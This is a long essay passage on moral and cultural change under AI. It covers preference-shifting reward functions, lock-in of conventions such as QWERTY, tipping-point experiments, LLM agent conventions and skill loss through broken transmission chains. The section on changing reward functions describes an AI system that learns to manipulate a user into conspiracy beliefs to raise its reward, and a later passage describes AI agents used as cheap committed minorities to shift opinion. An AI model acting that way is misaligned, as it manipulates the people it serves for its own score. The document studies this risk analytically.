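One way to assess a change is to look at how it came about. Buchanan and Powell count an improvement as moral progress only if people's own moral capacities, such as reasoning and sympathy, helped to bring it about. A shift that followed from argument and experience could pass this test, but one that happened because a recommendation algorithm was maximizing viewing time would fail. However, nobody's values develop without influence. Kulveit and colleagues note that the modern Western idea of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. A strict version of the test would also reject some good changes. Ending slavery in the United States, for example, took a civil war. Appeals to shared principles such as the Golden Rule had not settled the dispute, because slavery's defenders disagreed with its opponents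 about how to apply them.

Another test is whether people would still approve if they knew all the relevant facts, including how they came to hold their views. This works well for values that depend on false beliefs. The Xhosa would have kept their cattle if they had known that the ancestors would not return, and many defenders of slavery relied on false claims about enslaved people. The test is much less useful for settling differences in taste. The grandchildren in the eulogy example could learn how AI companies had promoted the service and still prefer the polished speech. Paul's argument also implies that they might not understand from facts alone what their grandparents gained from writing a eulogy themselves.

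Checking whether dissenters can still speak is useful because it doesn't require deciding in advance who is right. The test is whether people who keep the old values can defend them in public and live by them. Abolition does well on this test because it freed many people whom slavery had silenced to speak and publish. But the test is better at showing whether a society could notice a mistake than whether it has made one. A change that has persuaded everybody also passes easily. And where AI systems choose what each person sees, dissenters might be free to speak and still reach almost nobody.

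Lifespan, hunger and violence depend less on what people have come to value than their own judgments of the change do. Sauer and colleagues favor using several measures rather than one, and they discuss Martha Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities that governments should secure for everyone, including bodily health and control over one's environment. Control is especially relevant to AI, because a healthy and contented population would still score badly on it if they could no longer influence their government or culture. But the choice of what to measure also reflects values, and people who no longer cared about control might drop it from the list. Better health and safety can also have causes unrelated to a change in values. For example, Buchanan and Powell attribute much of the fall in European violence since about 1450 to states becoming better at keeping the peace.

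### AI systems that change the preferences they serve

The same problem arises when engineers train an AI system to satisfy its users. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe it mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Training usually uses a fixed reward function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much a person likes them. In their model, the scores also depend on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change.

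In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the idea, so he scores the first exposure −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later exposure +100. If the system adds up the scores he gives at the time, the total is 0 after two steps and +100 after three. Over three or more steps, the system therefore does best by converting him, although nobody designed it to manipulate people.

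Using only Bob's initial preferences would prevent this, but it creates another problem. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when training began, the system would keep him that way and convert him back if he ever changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in." Asking Bob again from time to time might not help, since he would ask to stay as he was. They compare eight possible goals for such a system:

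| Whose judgment the system tries to satisfy | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It can pay to change people early so that they give higher scores later |
| The person's at the end | Earlier objections do not count, so almost any influence can pay |
| The person's at the start | It can lock in the initial values, or make the later person miserable |
| The one the person would have had without the system | It cannot help people improve on that path, and may still push them off it |
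| The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often the system can do little or nothing |
| The person's right now, ignoring the future | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay, and the system is less capable |
| One "correct" set of values | Somebody has to choose the values |
| Every set of values the person could come to hold | If these disagree sharply, the system may have to do nothing |

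None of the eight works in every case, and it is impossible to tell from the numbers alone which influence is acceptable. Suppose the system were coaxing Bob into exercise he dreads at first but later loves. His scores could be identical, but many people would now want it to influence him. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help friends whose wishes change, even without a general theory of how to do it.

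*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) tries to make the problem more manageable. It argues that engineers need to know why a person's moral judgments have changed. If the person has reconsidered, training could give more weight to the later answers. If the answers only fluctuate, training should use methods that tolerate noise.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences. It compares the preferences expected under the system with those expected under a baseline, then adds up the gap over time, so a lasting shift can count for more than a larger temporary one. With a simple sum, a 2-point shift that lasts ten years totals 20, while a 6-point shift that fades after two years totals 12.

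Applying such limits to a whole culture would be harder. A small push in the same direction could stay within the limit for each person and still move an entire population. As AI reaches nearly everyone, researchers will also have fewer people whose preferences developed without it. A human baseline, such as a survey from before AI had much influence, would help for a while, but it would become less useful every year because people's values would have changed somewhat even without AI.

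## Models and experiments: how conventions become fixed and how they are overturned

A convention is a practice that people follow mainly because others follow it. Few drivers care which side of the road they use, for example, but they all have a strong reason to use the same side as everyone else. A convention can last for centuries without changing anyone's values. The motive for following one is simple enough that researchers can model it mathematically and create small conventions in a laboratory, where they can measure what it takes to undo them.

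### How an early lead becomes permanent

Like the Friday singing described earlier, conventions have increasing returns. The usual cause is a network effect, in which each new user makes something more valuable to its other users. A track gauge, for example, is worth more to a railway when more connecting lines use it, as *Path Dependence* explains.

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how chance can settle a contest between two such options in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). His earlier draft, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), begins with an island where cars arrive all at once and nobody minds which side they drive on. At first people drive on both sides. Then one side happens to become more common, perhaps because a dog ran into the road, and everyone else switches to it.

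In a small version of his model, musicians move to a town one at a time, and each picks one of two equally good notations for tunes, letters or numbers. Half of them prefer letters and half prefer numbers, and they arrive in random order. A musician gets 10 points for using the notation they prefer or 5 for using the other, plus 2 points for every musician already using the one they pick, because they can swap tunes with those musicians.

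The first few arrivals follow their own taste. But once letters are three users ahead, a newcomer who prefers numbers gets 5 + (3 × 2) = 11 points from letters and 10 from numbers, leaving out the points that both would earn anyway. The newcomer picks letters, and so does everyone afterward. Until one side leads by three, each arrival is equally likely to move the lead one step either way, so the chance that letters will win rises in equal steps:

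| Lead of letters over numbers | Chance that letters win |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 3 | 100% |

On average, a convention becomes fixed after only nine arrivals. If the first two musicians had happened to prefer numbers, the odds would have been five to one in favor of numbers instead.

Suppose the few users of numbers eventually leave, and all 60 musicians in the town now use letters. A musician who prefers numbers gets 5 + (59 × 2) = 123 points, but would get only 10 by switching alone. If everyone switched, that musician would get 128, but those who prefer letters would lose as much as the others gained.

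If somebody invented a third notation worth 30 points to everyone, the whole town would be better off using it, at 148 points each, but the first person to adopt it would get just 30. A small subsidy would not help, since even a musician who dislikes letters would need more than 93 points to go first. Arthur reaches a similar conclusion about policy: small taxes and subsidies cannot revive the losing option, while large ones may simply drive out the winner.

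### When an early lead does not last

Arthur's model produces permanent lock-in because it assumes that returns keep rising with every new user. If returns level off, both options can survive. For example, if a musician in the town only ever needs two partners, other users add at most 4 points. That cannot outweigh a 5-point difference in taste, so the town keeps both notations indefinitely. If returns diminish, as they do for hydroelectric power once the best dam sites are taken, the market also divides predictably.

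A less common option can also survive when users have different needs. Cotton mills used two kinds of spinning machine side by side until the 1920s, because one worked well with only a narrow range of cotton grades and the other could handle more.

Arthur also assumes that people must choose as soon as they arrive, keep what they chose, and look only at how many others have already adopted each option, and that nobody owns or promotes either technology. Letting people agree to move together loosens the lock-in, but letting them look ahead may not, because a standard that everyone expects to win attracts users for that reason alone.

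### The QWERTY dispute

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), by the economic historian Paul David, made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys so that the typebars would jam less often, and Remington took over manufacturing in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rivals soon had designs that avoided jamming, and some offered a more sensible layout. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

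David's explanation is touch typing, which began on Remington machines in the late 1880s. Typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had, and offices wanted the layout that most typists knew. Because typists could not easily retrain, manufacturers, who could rearrange keys cheaply, adopted the layout typists already used. David thought the industry had standardized on "the wrong system." August Dvorak had patented a rival layout in 1932, and US Navy experiments in the 1940s suggested that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

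Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reexamined the typing experiments and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. The Navy's study is weak evidence because Dvorak, who held the patent, was the Navy's chief expert on time-and-motion studies and oversaw the work. A later government test found little advantage in his keyboard, as has more recent ergonomic research. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further and argues that QWERTY and its national variants were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs.

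The critics seem to have the stronger case about Dvorak, but they have not shown that QWERTY's success was inevitable, and nobody disputes that it lasted. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) distinguishes the modest claim that the past influences the future, which it treats as hard to dispute, from the much stronger claim that the past traps people in choices that no longer suit them. The keyboard is good evidence of influence but weak evidence that people are trapped.

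To prove the stronger claim, researchers would need independent tests showing that the rival layout was better by enough to cover the cost of switching. They would also have to show that people kept the old layout because they could not coordinate, rather than because the gain was too small to bother with. Typists can now change layouts in their computer's settings without asking anyone else, and hardly any do. That suggests the gain is small, or that habit matters more than network effects. In a later reply to his critics, David accepted that judging the harm means comparing history with paths that nobody took.

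The same difficulty would arise with AI. If everyone had written with the same few assistants for fifty years, researchers might easily show that the resulting style had lasted but find it nearly impossible to show that people would otherwise have written better. But whether the style was permanent doesn't depend on whether the alternative would have been better.

### Leaving together

Sweden drove on the left until 1967, although most of its cars came from countries that drove on the right and so had the steering wheel on the left. This made it harder to see when overtaking. Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, uses the case to show why some changes cannot happen gradually. A driver who switched to the right early would soon have crashed, so the change could not spread from one driver to the next. Instead, the whole country changed sides at an appointed time.

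Sweden's government had the authority to set a date for the change and enforce it, but no one has that authority over most cultural practices. The change also didn't require reviving lost knowledge, since everyone could already drive.

People can sometimes abandon a convention together without the state, as the political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 in an account of Chinese footbinding. Families bound their daughters' feet, even if they hated the practice, because they feared that the girls could not otherwise marry. Reformers set up associations whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise gave unbound girls husbands. After lasting for centuries, the practice collapsed within roughly a generation in the early twentieth century. Missionaries, nationalists and the new republican government were also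 campaigning against it, so the pledges were not the only cause. But Mackie's account explains why such a painful practice could last so long and then end so quickly.

### How large a committed minority must be

A group can also overturn a convention by refusing to follow it. Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online for *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed both of them a picture of a face. The two earned money if they typed the same name for it and lost money if they didn't. Participants didn't know how large their group was and had no reason to seek agreement with anyone but their current partner. Every group soon settled on one name.

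The researchers then added a committed minority, people working for them who always used a different name. In the five groups where this minority made up 21% or less, only about 6% of the ordinary participants were using the new name by the end. In the five groups where it made up 25% to 31%, most of the ordinary participants switched. Two of the groups had opposite outcomes even though their minorities differed by only one person.

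Centola and colleagues use a model to explain how a quarter of a group can overturn a convention held by the other three-quarters. In the model, people choose the name that would have worked best with their most recent partners. Participants behaved as if they remembered about twelve partners. Someone who meets committed members a quarter of the time will usually see the new name about three times in twelve, which is not enough to change their mind. But about 1.4% of the time they will see it seven or more times by chance, and then they switch. With a committed minority of 15%, this happens about one-twentieth as often. Each person who switches makes the new name more common for everyone else. Above a certain minority size, these switches lead to more switches, while below it the people who switched gradually go back to the old name.

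Centola and colleagues acknowledge that the 25% threshold is not universal. Longer memories raise it, though in their model it stays well below half even when people remember more than 100 encounters. Emotional attachment to the old practice could raise it too. The participants had used their convention for only minutes and had no long-standing habit to unlearn. The committed minority also never got discouraged, which would be hard for people who personally suffer for breaking with a convention.

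### Why groups stay stuck

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) tested whether a group would change its norm without anyone planted in it, in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*. They divided 1,020 students into 54 groups, most with 20 members. Participants were repeatedly paired at random, and each chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Then green became more profitable for one participant after another, until nearly everyone would have been better off if the group had switched. Everyone knew this was happening. But partners who chose different colors both paid a penalty, which was highest for people whose color was rare.

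Whether a person gains by choosing green depends on the benefit *b* of choosing the better color, the maximum penalty *p*, and the share *q* of the group already choosing green. Choosing green rather than blue raises the person's expected penalty by (1 − 2*q*) × *p*, so the person gains by choosing green once *q* exceeds 0.5 − 0.5 × *b*/*p*. When the benefit is 40% of the maximum penalty, for example, this threshold is 30% of the group. The first people to choose green still take a loss, and Andreoni and colleagues predicted that enough people would do so only if the threshold was below about 35%.

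| What the researchers changed | Threshold | Groups that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Participants set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| A poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| A reward for early switchers | 43% | 3 of 6 |
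| Faster feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The prediction was right for 23 of the 24 groups in the first four rows. The most troubling result is that the baseline groups kept a norm that hardly anyone still wanted. People who could lower the penalty mostly raised it. *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, the researchers' later summary, reports that those who still preferred blue set high penalties first, and then people who preferred green did the same to avoid the cost of a messy transition.

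Polls helped even though they changed nobody's payoffs. How preferences shifted was already public, but a vote apparently convinced people that others were ready to act on the change. Faster feedback had no such effect. It discouraged would-be leaders by quickly showing them that everyone else was still choosing blue. Social media might have either effect, depending on whether it shows people what others want or only what they currently do.

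Both experiments bear on one of the four requirements for a reversal, people's ability to change together. They provide little evidence about the other three. Participants had no skills to relearn, and sessions in the second experiment lasted less than 75 minutes, while real conventions can outlive the people who remember the alternative.

### Conventions among language models

AI agents also form conventions with each other. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, adapted the naming experiment to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They usually ran groups of 24 copies of the same model. Two agents at a time each picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see a record of its last five rounds. Although the instructions did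 not mention a wider group, the agents converged on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. Groups of up to 200 also reached agreement.

The groups also had preferences that the individual agents lacked. Offered only Q or M, a copy of Llama 3.1 with no history chose each about half the time. But an agent that had failed with M and then with Q chose M next 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M returned to Q only 45% of the time. Asymmetries like this pushed populations toward M. Testing the first choices of single copies would not have revealed this preference.

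The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention varied widely. With Llama 3, it could be as low as 2%, or one agent in a group of 48. Overturning the stronger convention in a Llama 2 group took a 67% majority. Llama 3.1 groups that started with the weaker letter abandoned it without outside pressure.

These results count against assuming that 25%, or any other number, will hold for AI agents. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. A letter also has no meaning or history, unlike a form of greeting or a rule about inheritance. The groups that matter most here mix people and AI agents, and Ashery and colleagues left those for future work.

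### Why long stability can end suddenly

Unlike isolated laboratory conventions, real practices tend to sustain one another. Cars made it practical to live in suburbs, and people who live in suburbs need cars. Jansson treats culture as a system of such links. Beliefs are linked too, because people judge a new idea partly by how well it fits what they already think. Each idea they accept makes similar ones easier to accept. People can drop a peripheral belief fairly easily, but giving up a core one, such as belief in a divine plan, may mean rethinking every belief that depends on it.

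The same links can make a collapse sudden. A system can absorb strain while people patch it, as astronomers did for centuries by adding more circles to a model with the earth at its center. Eventually one part fails, and several others lose their support. Censorship, surveillance and Soviet backing held the East German state together through years of economic stagnation. By late 1989 protests were growing and neighboring countries had opened their borders, and an official's mistake at a press conference was enough to set off the collapse.

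Differences between people can produce equally abrupt change. *Modelling social norms* describes a model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter in which each person joins in once enough others have, and how many is enough varies from person to person. In a group of ten musicians, one might switch to a new notation regardless of the others, another once one person has, a third once two have, and so on, until all ten have switched. If the second musician instead waits for two others, the first switches and nobody follows, although the two groups would look almost identical in a survey.

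Jansson's account is a framework with many illustrations, most of them chosen after the outcome was known, and it cannot be used to predict when a strained system will break. It is still a reason to doubt that a culture shaped by AI would be permanent just because it had been stable for decades. But a collapse would not necessarily bring back what came before, just as East Germans did not return to the Germany of 1932 when their state collapsed.

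### When AI agents are part of the majority

AI seems most likely to hold a convention in place where software penalizes people for departing from it. Hiring systems might give low scores to applications written in unfamiliar styles, or coding assistants might work best with the programming languages that were popular when their training data was written. Defaults can also reinforce conventions, because if most people accept the wording an assistant offers, its usual phrasing becomes what everybody expects. Jansson suggests that language models could preserve present-day norms and biases by reproducing them worldwide, though he also thinks that new combinations of ideas could have the opposite effect. Feedback between chatbots and their users' beliefs could strengthen either tendency.

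But AI can also make conventions matter less. A chatbot can switch between British and American spelling on request, and machine translation lets people deal with each other without sharing a language. In the musicians' town, a program that instantly converted letters into numbers would remove the network effect, so everyone could use the notation they liked.

The rule that Andreoni and colleagues used shows how much depends on this difference. Take a convention with a threshold of 30%, and suppose that half of the partners a person deals with are AI agents. People gain by switching once the following share of *people* has already switched:

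| What the AI agents do | Share of people needed |
|---|---|
| Always keep to the old practice | 60% |
| Switch at the same rate as people | 30% |
| Handle either practice without trouble | 10% |

In the first row, people who have switched must make up 30% of all partners, which is 60% of the human half. If agents of this kind made up more than 70% of partners, people could not reach the threshold even if they all switched. In the last row, a mismatch can only happen with another person, so the expected penalty falls by half while the benefit stays the same. These figures are calculated rather than observed, and they assume that people meet partners at random. A group that dealt mainly with its own members could keep a different practice whatever the AI agents did.

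Rigid agents could also stop a change earlier by replacing the people who would have switched second or third. In the group of ten musicians, replacing one early follower with an agent that never switches would leave the first musician as the only one to switch.

AI agents also differ from a human majority in that a company can change millions of them with an update. If such agents were 40% of everyone's partners and their developer moved them all to a new practice overnight, they would pass the 30% threshold without any human joining them, and people would then have a reason to follow. An update could therefore produce the kind of coordinated exit that the government had to organize in Sweden, but it could also overturn a convention that people were happy with. Centola and colleagues saw a similar application of their results in China, where researchers have argued that the government pays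 people to pose as ordinary users and shift conversations on social media. A committed minority of AI agents would be much cheaper to assemble than one made up of paid people, and its members would not get discouraged.

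## Models and archaeology: how skills die out when too few people learn them

A society that wants a lost skill back is usually in a worse position than Sweden's drivers were, because most people learn a skill from someone who already has it. The line of teachers and learners that keeps a skill alive is called a transmission chain. It breaks suddenly if the last people who know the skill die without students. A skill can also be lost gradually, even while every generation has plenty of students. An apprentice netmaker may copy her master's knots but never notice that he soaks the cord first, so her own apprentices never see it done.

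### Why copying wears a skill down

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich worked out when this wear outpaces improvement. In the model that Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, proposed, each new generation tries to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. Most learners end up worse than that person, but a few end up better through luck or experiment, and the best of them becomes the example for the next generation. The average skill then changes in each generation by

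**−α + β(0.577 + ln N)**

Here α is how far a typical learner falls short of the teacher, β is how widely the learners' results are spread, and N is the number of people learning from the same pool of experts. The formula adds up three effects:

- The best of N people is better than the average person by β × ln N (the natural logarithm of N), since a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional.
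- A typical copy of that best person falls short by α.
- A few learners do far better than the rest, which raises the average copy above the typical one by 0.577β.

The skill holds steady when these effects cancel out, which happens at N = e^(α/β − 0.577). For a skill with α/β = 7, that is about 616 learners. With 1,000 learners the average rises by 0.48β per generation, and with 300 it falls by 0.72β. At this level of difficulty, only about one learner in 1,100 surpasses the master, so a generation of 1,000 has a 60% chance of producing at least one who does, and a generation of 300 has a 24% chance.

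The number of learners needed rises steeply with difficulty:

| α/β (higher means harder to copy) | Learners needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 6 | 227 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,674 |
| 9 | 4,550 |

A shrinking population should therefore lose its hardest skills first and may keep improving its easy ones. Henrich adds that a gifted person in a small group may rediscover a lost technique, but that the group will gradually lose it again for the same reason.

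The decline is reversible in the model, because the skill starts to grow again whenever the number of learners recovers, but the growth is slow. Ten generations with 300 learners lower skill by 7.2β, and 1,000 learners would need about fifteen generations, or nearly four centuries, to regain that loss.

### The Tasmanian dispute

Henrich built the model to explain a puzzle about Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of those and hundreds more. Archaeologists have found bone tools in Tasmania that are at least 18,000 years old. At one site, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago. By 4,000 years ago there was one for every fifteen, and then bone tools disappeared. Fish bones vanished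 at about the same time, and the Tasmanians whom Europeans met were disgusted at the idea of eating fish. Stone tools, which are easier to learn to make, improved slightly.

Henrich argues that isolation shrank the pool of people who could learn from one another. In his example, the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000. By his formula, this would turn growth into decline for any skill with α/β between about 7.5 and 8.9. The cold climate seems a poor alternative explanation. The peoples of Tierra del Fuego lived farther south in similar conditions, but they fished with nets and barbed spears and made bone-tipped arrows in a fourteen-step process. They also kept in contact with larger groups to the north.

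*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) rejects both the model and its use in Tasmania. Vaesen and colleagues argue that bone points are the only kind of artifact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Bone points were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface, and the Tasmanians went on making baskets, waterproof shelters and canoes. If so, they gave up one of their simpler skills, which is the opposite of what the model predicts. Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, while Henrich describes crude rafts that women sometimes pulled along by swimming. Some archaeologists also suspect that the fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals.

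Their second objection is that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, not from the best expert available. If everyone learned only from a parent, population size would make no difference. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* by citing evidence that people learn from their parents first and then switch to someone more successful if they see one. They also cite a version of the formula in which learners copy the best person only part of the time, which slows the change but does not change the threshold.

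A weakness of that version is that it treats learning from a parent as free of loss, since it gives a change of zero when everyone copies a parent. If children lose as much when copying a parent as when copying a master, and half of all learning comes from parents, the threshold for α/β = 7 rises from 616 to about 380,000, so far more people would be needed to keep a skill alive. A change in their number would still have an effect, but a smaller one.

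Comparisons across societies have given mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause of complex technology, such as environmental risk. Two supported a link with population size and six did not. Henrich and colleagues reply that the six used census counts, whereas the theory concerns the number of people who share knowledge, including across group boundaries. The distinction is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test until somebody measures how many people share knowledge. Henrich and colleagues left Tasmania for a separate paper, saying that the theory depends little on it.

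Nobody in the dispute denies that imperfect copying can erode a skill, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat any number in the table as a safe minimum. Vaesen and colleagues point out that learners can make up for a shortage of gifted people by practicing more, and that specialization can raise a society's level of skill even while it reduces the number of people learning each trade. Some modern professions get by with a few hundred practitioners for that reason.

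Henrich's less famous example, from the Pacific, is more relevant to whether lost skills can be recovered. The Banks Islanders forgot how to make canoes and for a time had none. By the mid-nineteenth century, people on the largest island were relearning the skill, but their canoes were cruder than the old ones and could reach only nearby islands.

### Testing group size in the laboratory

Experiments avoid the gaps in the archaeological record. In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (2013), Derex and colleagues had students make virtual tools in a computer game, in groups of different sizes. All 366 participants were men, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. Larger groups were better at keeping and improving what they knew. In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe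 and Mesoudi found a similar effect when 80 people solved jigsaw puzzles.

Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalyzed the data from the computer game and concluded that larger groups did worse. Derex and colleagues replied that the result depends on whether one measures individuals or groups. Suppose each member of a pair has a 30% chance of retaining a difficult design, and each member of a group of sixteen has a 20% chance. The individuals in the larger group do worse, but the chance that at least one of them retains the design is 97%, compared with 51% for the pair. The group's result matters more for the survival of a skill, because one person who still has it can teach the others.

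All this happened within a session, among people who wanted to do well at the task. When machines can perform a skill, too few people may want to learn it.

### Giving up training in advance

The N in Henrich's formula is the number of learners, not inhabitants, so it can collapse in a country whose population is growing. It could collapse even before machines are any good at an occupation, because people may stop training for it if they expect machines to take it over (anticipatory disinvestment). Suppose an apprenticeship costs a trainee 100 in lost pay and then raises her pay by 20 a year. She needs five years of work afterward to break even, so she will choose another occupation if she expects to be replaced after four. The trade loses her even if her forecast is wrong by twenty years.

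Employers face a similar choice. Junior staff often learn by doing simple work that an AI system can now do for less. A firm that stops hiring them saves money immediately and can hope to recruit experienced people later from firms that kept training. If every firm does this, there will eventually be no experienced people left to recruit.

Such expectations can form quickly, as they have in mathematics. Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, describes colleagues who thought AI could not do research-level mathematics and, within about half a year, came to think it could solve many research problems. Some now expect it to solve every problem before a human does. Harlev, a doctoral student, wants hiring committees to say in this year's job advertisements which human activities they will still reward. The request makes sense as a response to anticipatory disinvestment,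 since students are deciding now whether a long training is worth it.

Outside the research literature, Safstrom (2026) warns in *Companies are pouring billions into AI and cutting training budgets* that firms are already making this mistake. She heads the foundation of a professional body for human resources managers, who have an interest in training budgets, and budgets could be shrinking partly because courses are cheaper. Hiring figures for juniors would be better evidence, provided researchers compared occupations more exposed to AI with those less exposed. Otherwise, they could mistake an ordinary downturn, in which firms also tend to cut junior posts first, for the start of a breakdown in how skills are passed on.

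The formula also treats learners as interchangeable, even though the effect of losing two-thirds of them depends on who remains. Enthusiasts who would do the work unpaid might sustain a craft better than a larger group of reluctant apprentices. But the most talented people may be the first to leave if they have the best alternatives.

### Models of knowledge collapse

Economists have modeled a related danger, in which each person's sensible use of AI depletes the knowledge that everyone shares. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, distinguish general knowledge from knowledge of one's own situation. An investor, for example, needs to know both how stocks differ from bonds and how much risk she can bear. People usually learn both kinds together, and Acemoglu and colleagues assume that this effort also adds a little to the general knowledge everyone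 shares. Good personal advice from AI gives people less reason to make the effort. If the advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back on learning, general knowledge eventually vanishes in the model, even though the personal advice remains good.

A toy version shows why recovery can be difficult. In it, a society's general knowledge starts at 10 points and halves every generation, but gains 5 if everyone studies. Studying takes 3 points of effort per person. Without AI, studying is always worth the effort because it brings each person at least 4 points. With very accurate AI, studying brings only a quarter of the current general knowledge, and with less accurate AI it brings half.

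| Generation | AI available | Stock of knowledge | Gain from studying | Who studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very accurate | 10 | 2.5 | Nobody |
| 2 | Very accurate | 5 | 1.3 | Nobody |
| 3 | None | 2.5 | At least 4 | Everyone |
| 4 | Less accurate | 6.3 | 3.1 | Everyone |
| 5 | Less accurate | 8.1 | 4.1 | Everyone |

If the society had switched straight to the less accurate AI in the third generation, studying would have brought only 1.3 points and the decline would have continued. It had to do without AI until its knowledge had risen back above 6. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary from the MIT research center that published the paper, likewise concludes from the full model that a temporary moratorium on AI agents would rebuild public knowledge and a permanent cap on their accuracy would then protect it.

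This is the kind of hysteresis described earlier, which Henrich's model lacks. Few governments could easily adopt the cure, since it requires people to give up advice that helps each of them individually. A less drastic measure in the paper is to get better at pooling what people learn, which always makes collapse less likely.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model consists of identical, non-overlapping generations, each making a single choice about effort. Real societies contain grandparents who learned before the technology arrived and can pass on what they know. This overlap would slow a collapse and give people time to notice it. Whether it would prevent one depends on whether young people want to be taught, and in the model AI weakens that desire.

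A bigger problem is that general knowledge in the model comes from human effort, whereas AI now produces a great deal of it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) discusses OpenAI's release of 372 papers of AI-generated mathematics. He expects that the ideas would have all sorts of uses once human mathematicians understood them, and he wants to keep human understanding at the center of the field. He also notes the alternative of leaving both the understanding and the applications to AI. In that case, the stock of knowledge would keep growing rather than collapse, but the part that people could use without a machine might shrink, making them less independent.

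### A conference that asks authors to explain themselves

Theoretical computer scientists have begun experimenting with rules that reward understanding. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of their leading conferences, received about 800 submissions in each of the past two years. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone cares about them. The committee feared that it would receive far more papers, that their quality would drop and that speakers would be unable to answer basic questions about their own results.

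For STOC's 2027 meeting, each person may be an author on at most five submissions. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use language models if they disclose it. Every paper also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author, visible on screen, explains the main ideas and difficulties. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

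Despite the limit, STOC lists 1,665 submissions, more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee had expected. The video requirement is more relevant to the survival of a skill, because it gives researchers a reason to understand proofs they no longer need to find themselves. But the rules protect only the ability to explain proofs, and researchers' own habits determine whether they also practice finding them. A mathematician who spends years mastering machine-made arguments may become excellent at teaching them and never learn to tell which of her own half-formed ideas is worth a month's work. The rules work because a conference can offer something scarce, a place on its program. A trade whose customers care only about the product has no similar way to make its members learn.

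### Can AI keep the chain going?

Henrich's model suggests that an AI system could help a great deal by storing what the best practitioners know and teaching it to anyone who asks. If the system perfectly preserves the best expert's ability and teaches it as well as that expert did, the average level of the skill with α/β = 7 and 300 learners falls by 0.72β in the first generation. It then stops falling, because every later generation copies the same expert instead of a slightly worse successor. If the system also learns from any student who surpasses it, the skill can improve. The size of the group then hardly matters, as long as someone still learns the skill.

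It is uncertain how much of a craft such a system could capture, because people struggle to put some of what they know into words. Teaching everyone the same way might also reduce the variation in results that produces improvement. If AI tuition cut α by 30% but β by half, learners would be more competent on average, but the share who surpassed their teacher would fall from one in 1,100 to one in 18,000, so people would keep the skill but rarely add to it.

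AI can replace the master more easily than the apprentice, who has to want the skill and spend years practicing it. Peterson (2025), in *Training for Obsolescence?*, suggests why apprentices may be scarce for the skills AI teaches best. He models a school planner who adopts AI for the subjects it teaches well, without considering that it will also lower the wages those skills earn. His assumption that AI tends to lower wages for the same skills it teaches well rests on a pilot survey and needs better evidence, but it is plausible, since a system that can explain each step of a task can often do the task. Go is an encouraging exception. Its professionals kept training after AlphaGo because the public still wants to watch people play.

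An AI system that people rely on for a skill could fail, become too expensive or start to teach the skill badly. If people had used it only to learn the skill, a generation of skilled people would still be alive and could start teaching, though clumsily at first. If it had done the work for them, nobody would be left who could do the work or teach it. Trials of whether individual users lose skills are relevant to how fast people could come to depend on AI in this second way. A society could guard against this by keeping some practitioners who work and teach without the system, but it would have to pay them through the years when they seemed unnecessary.

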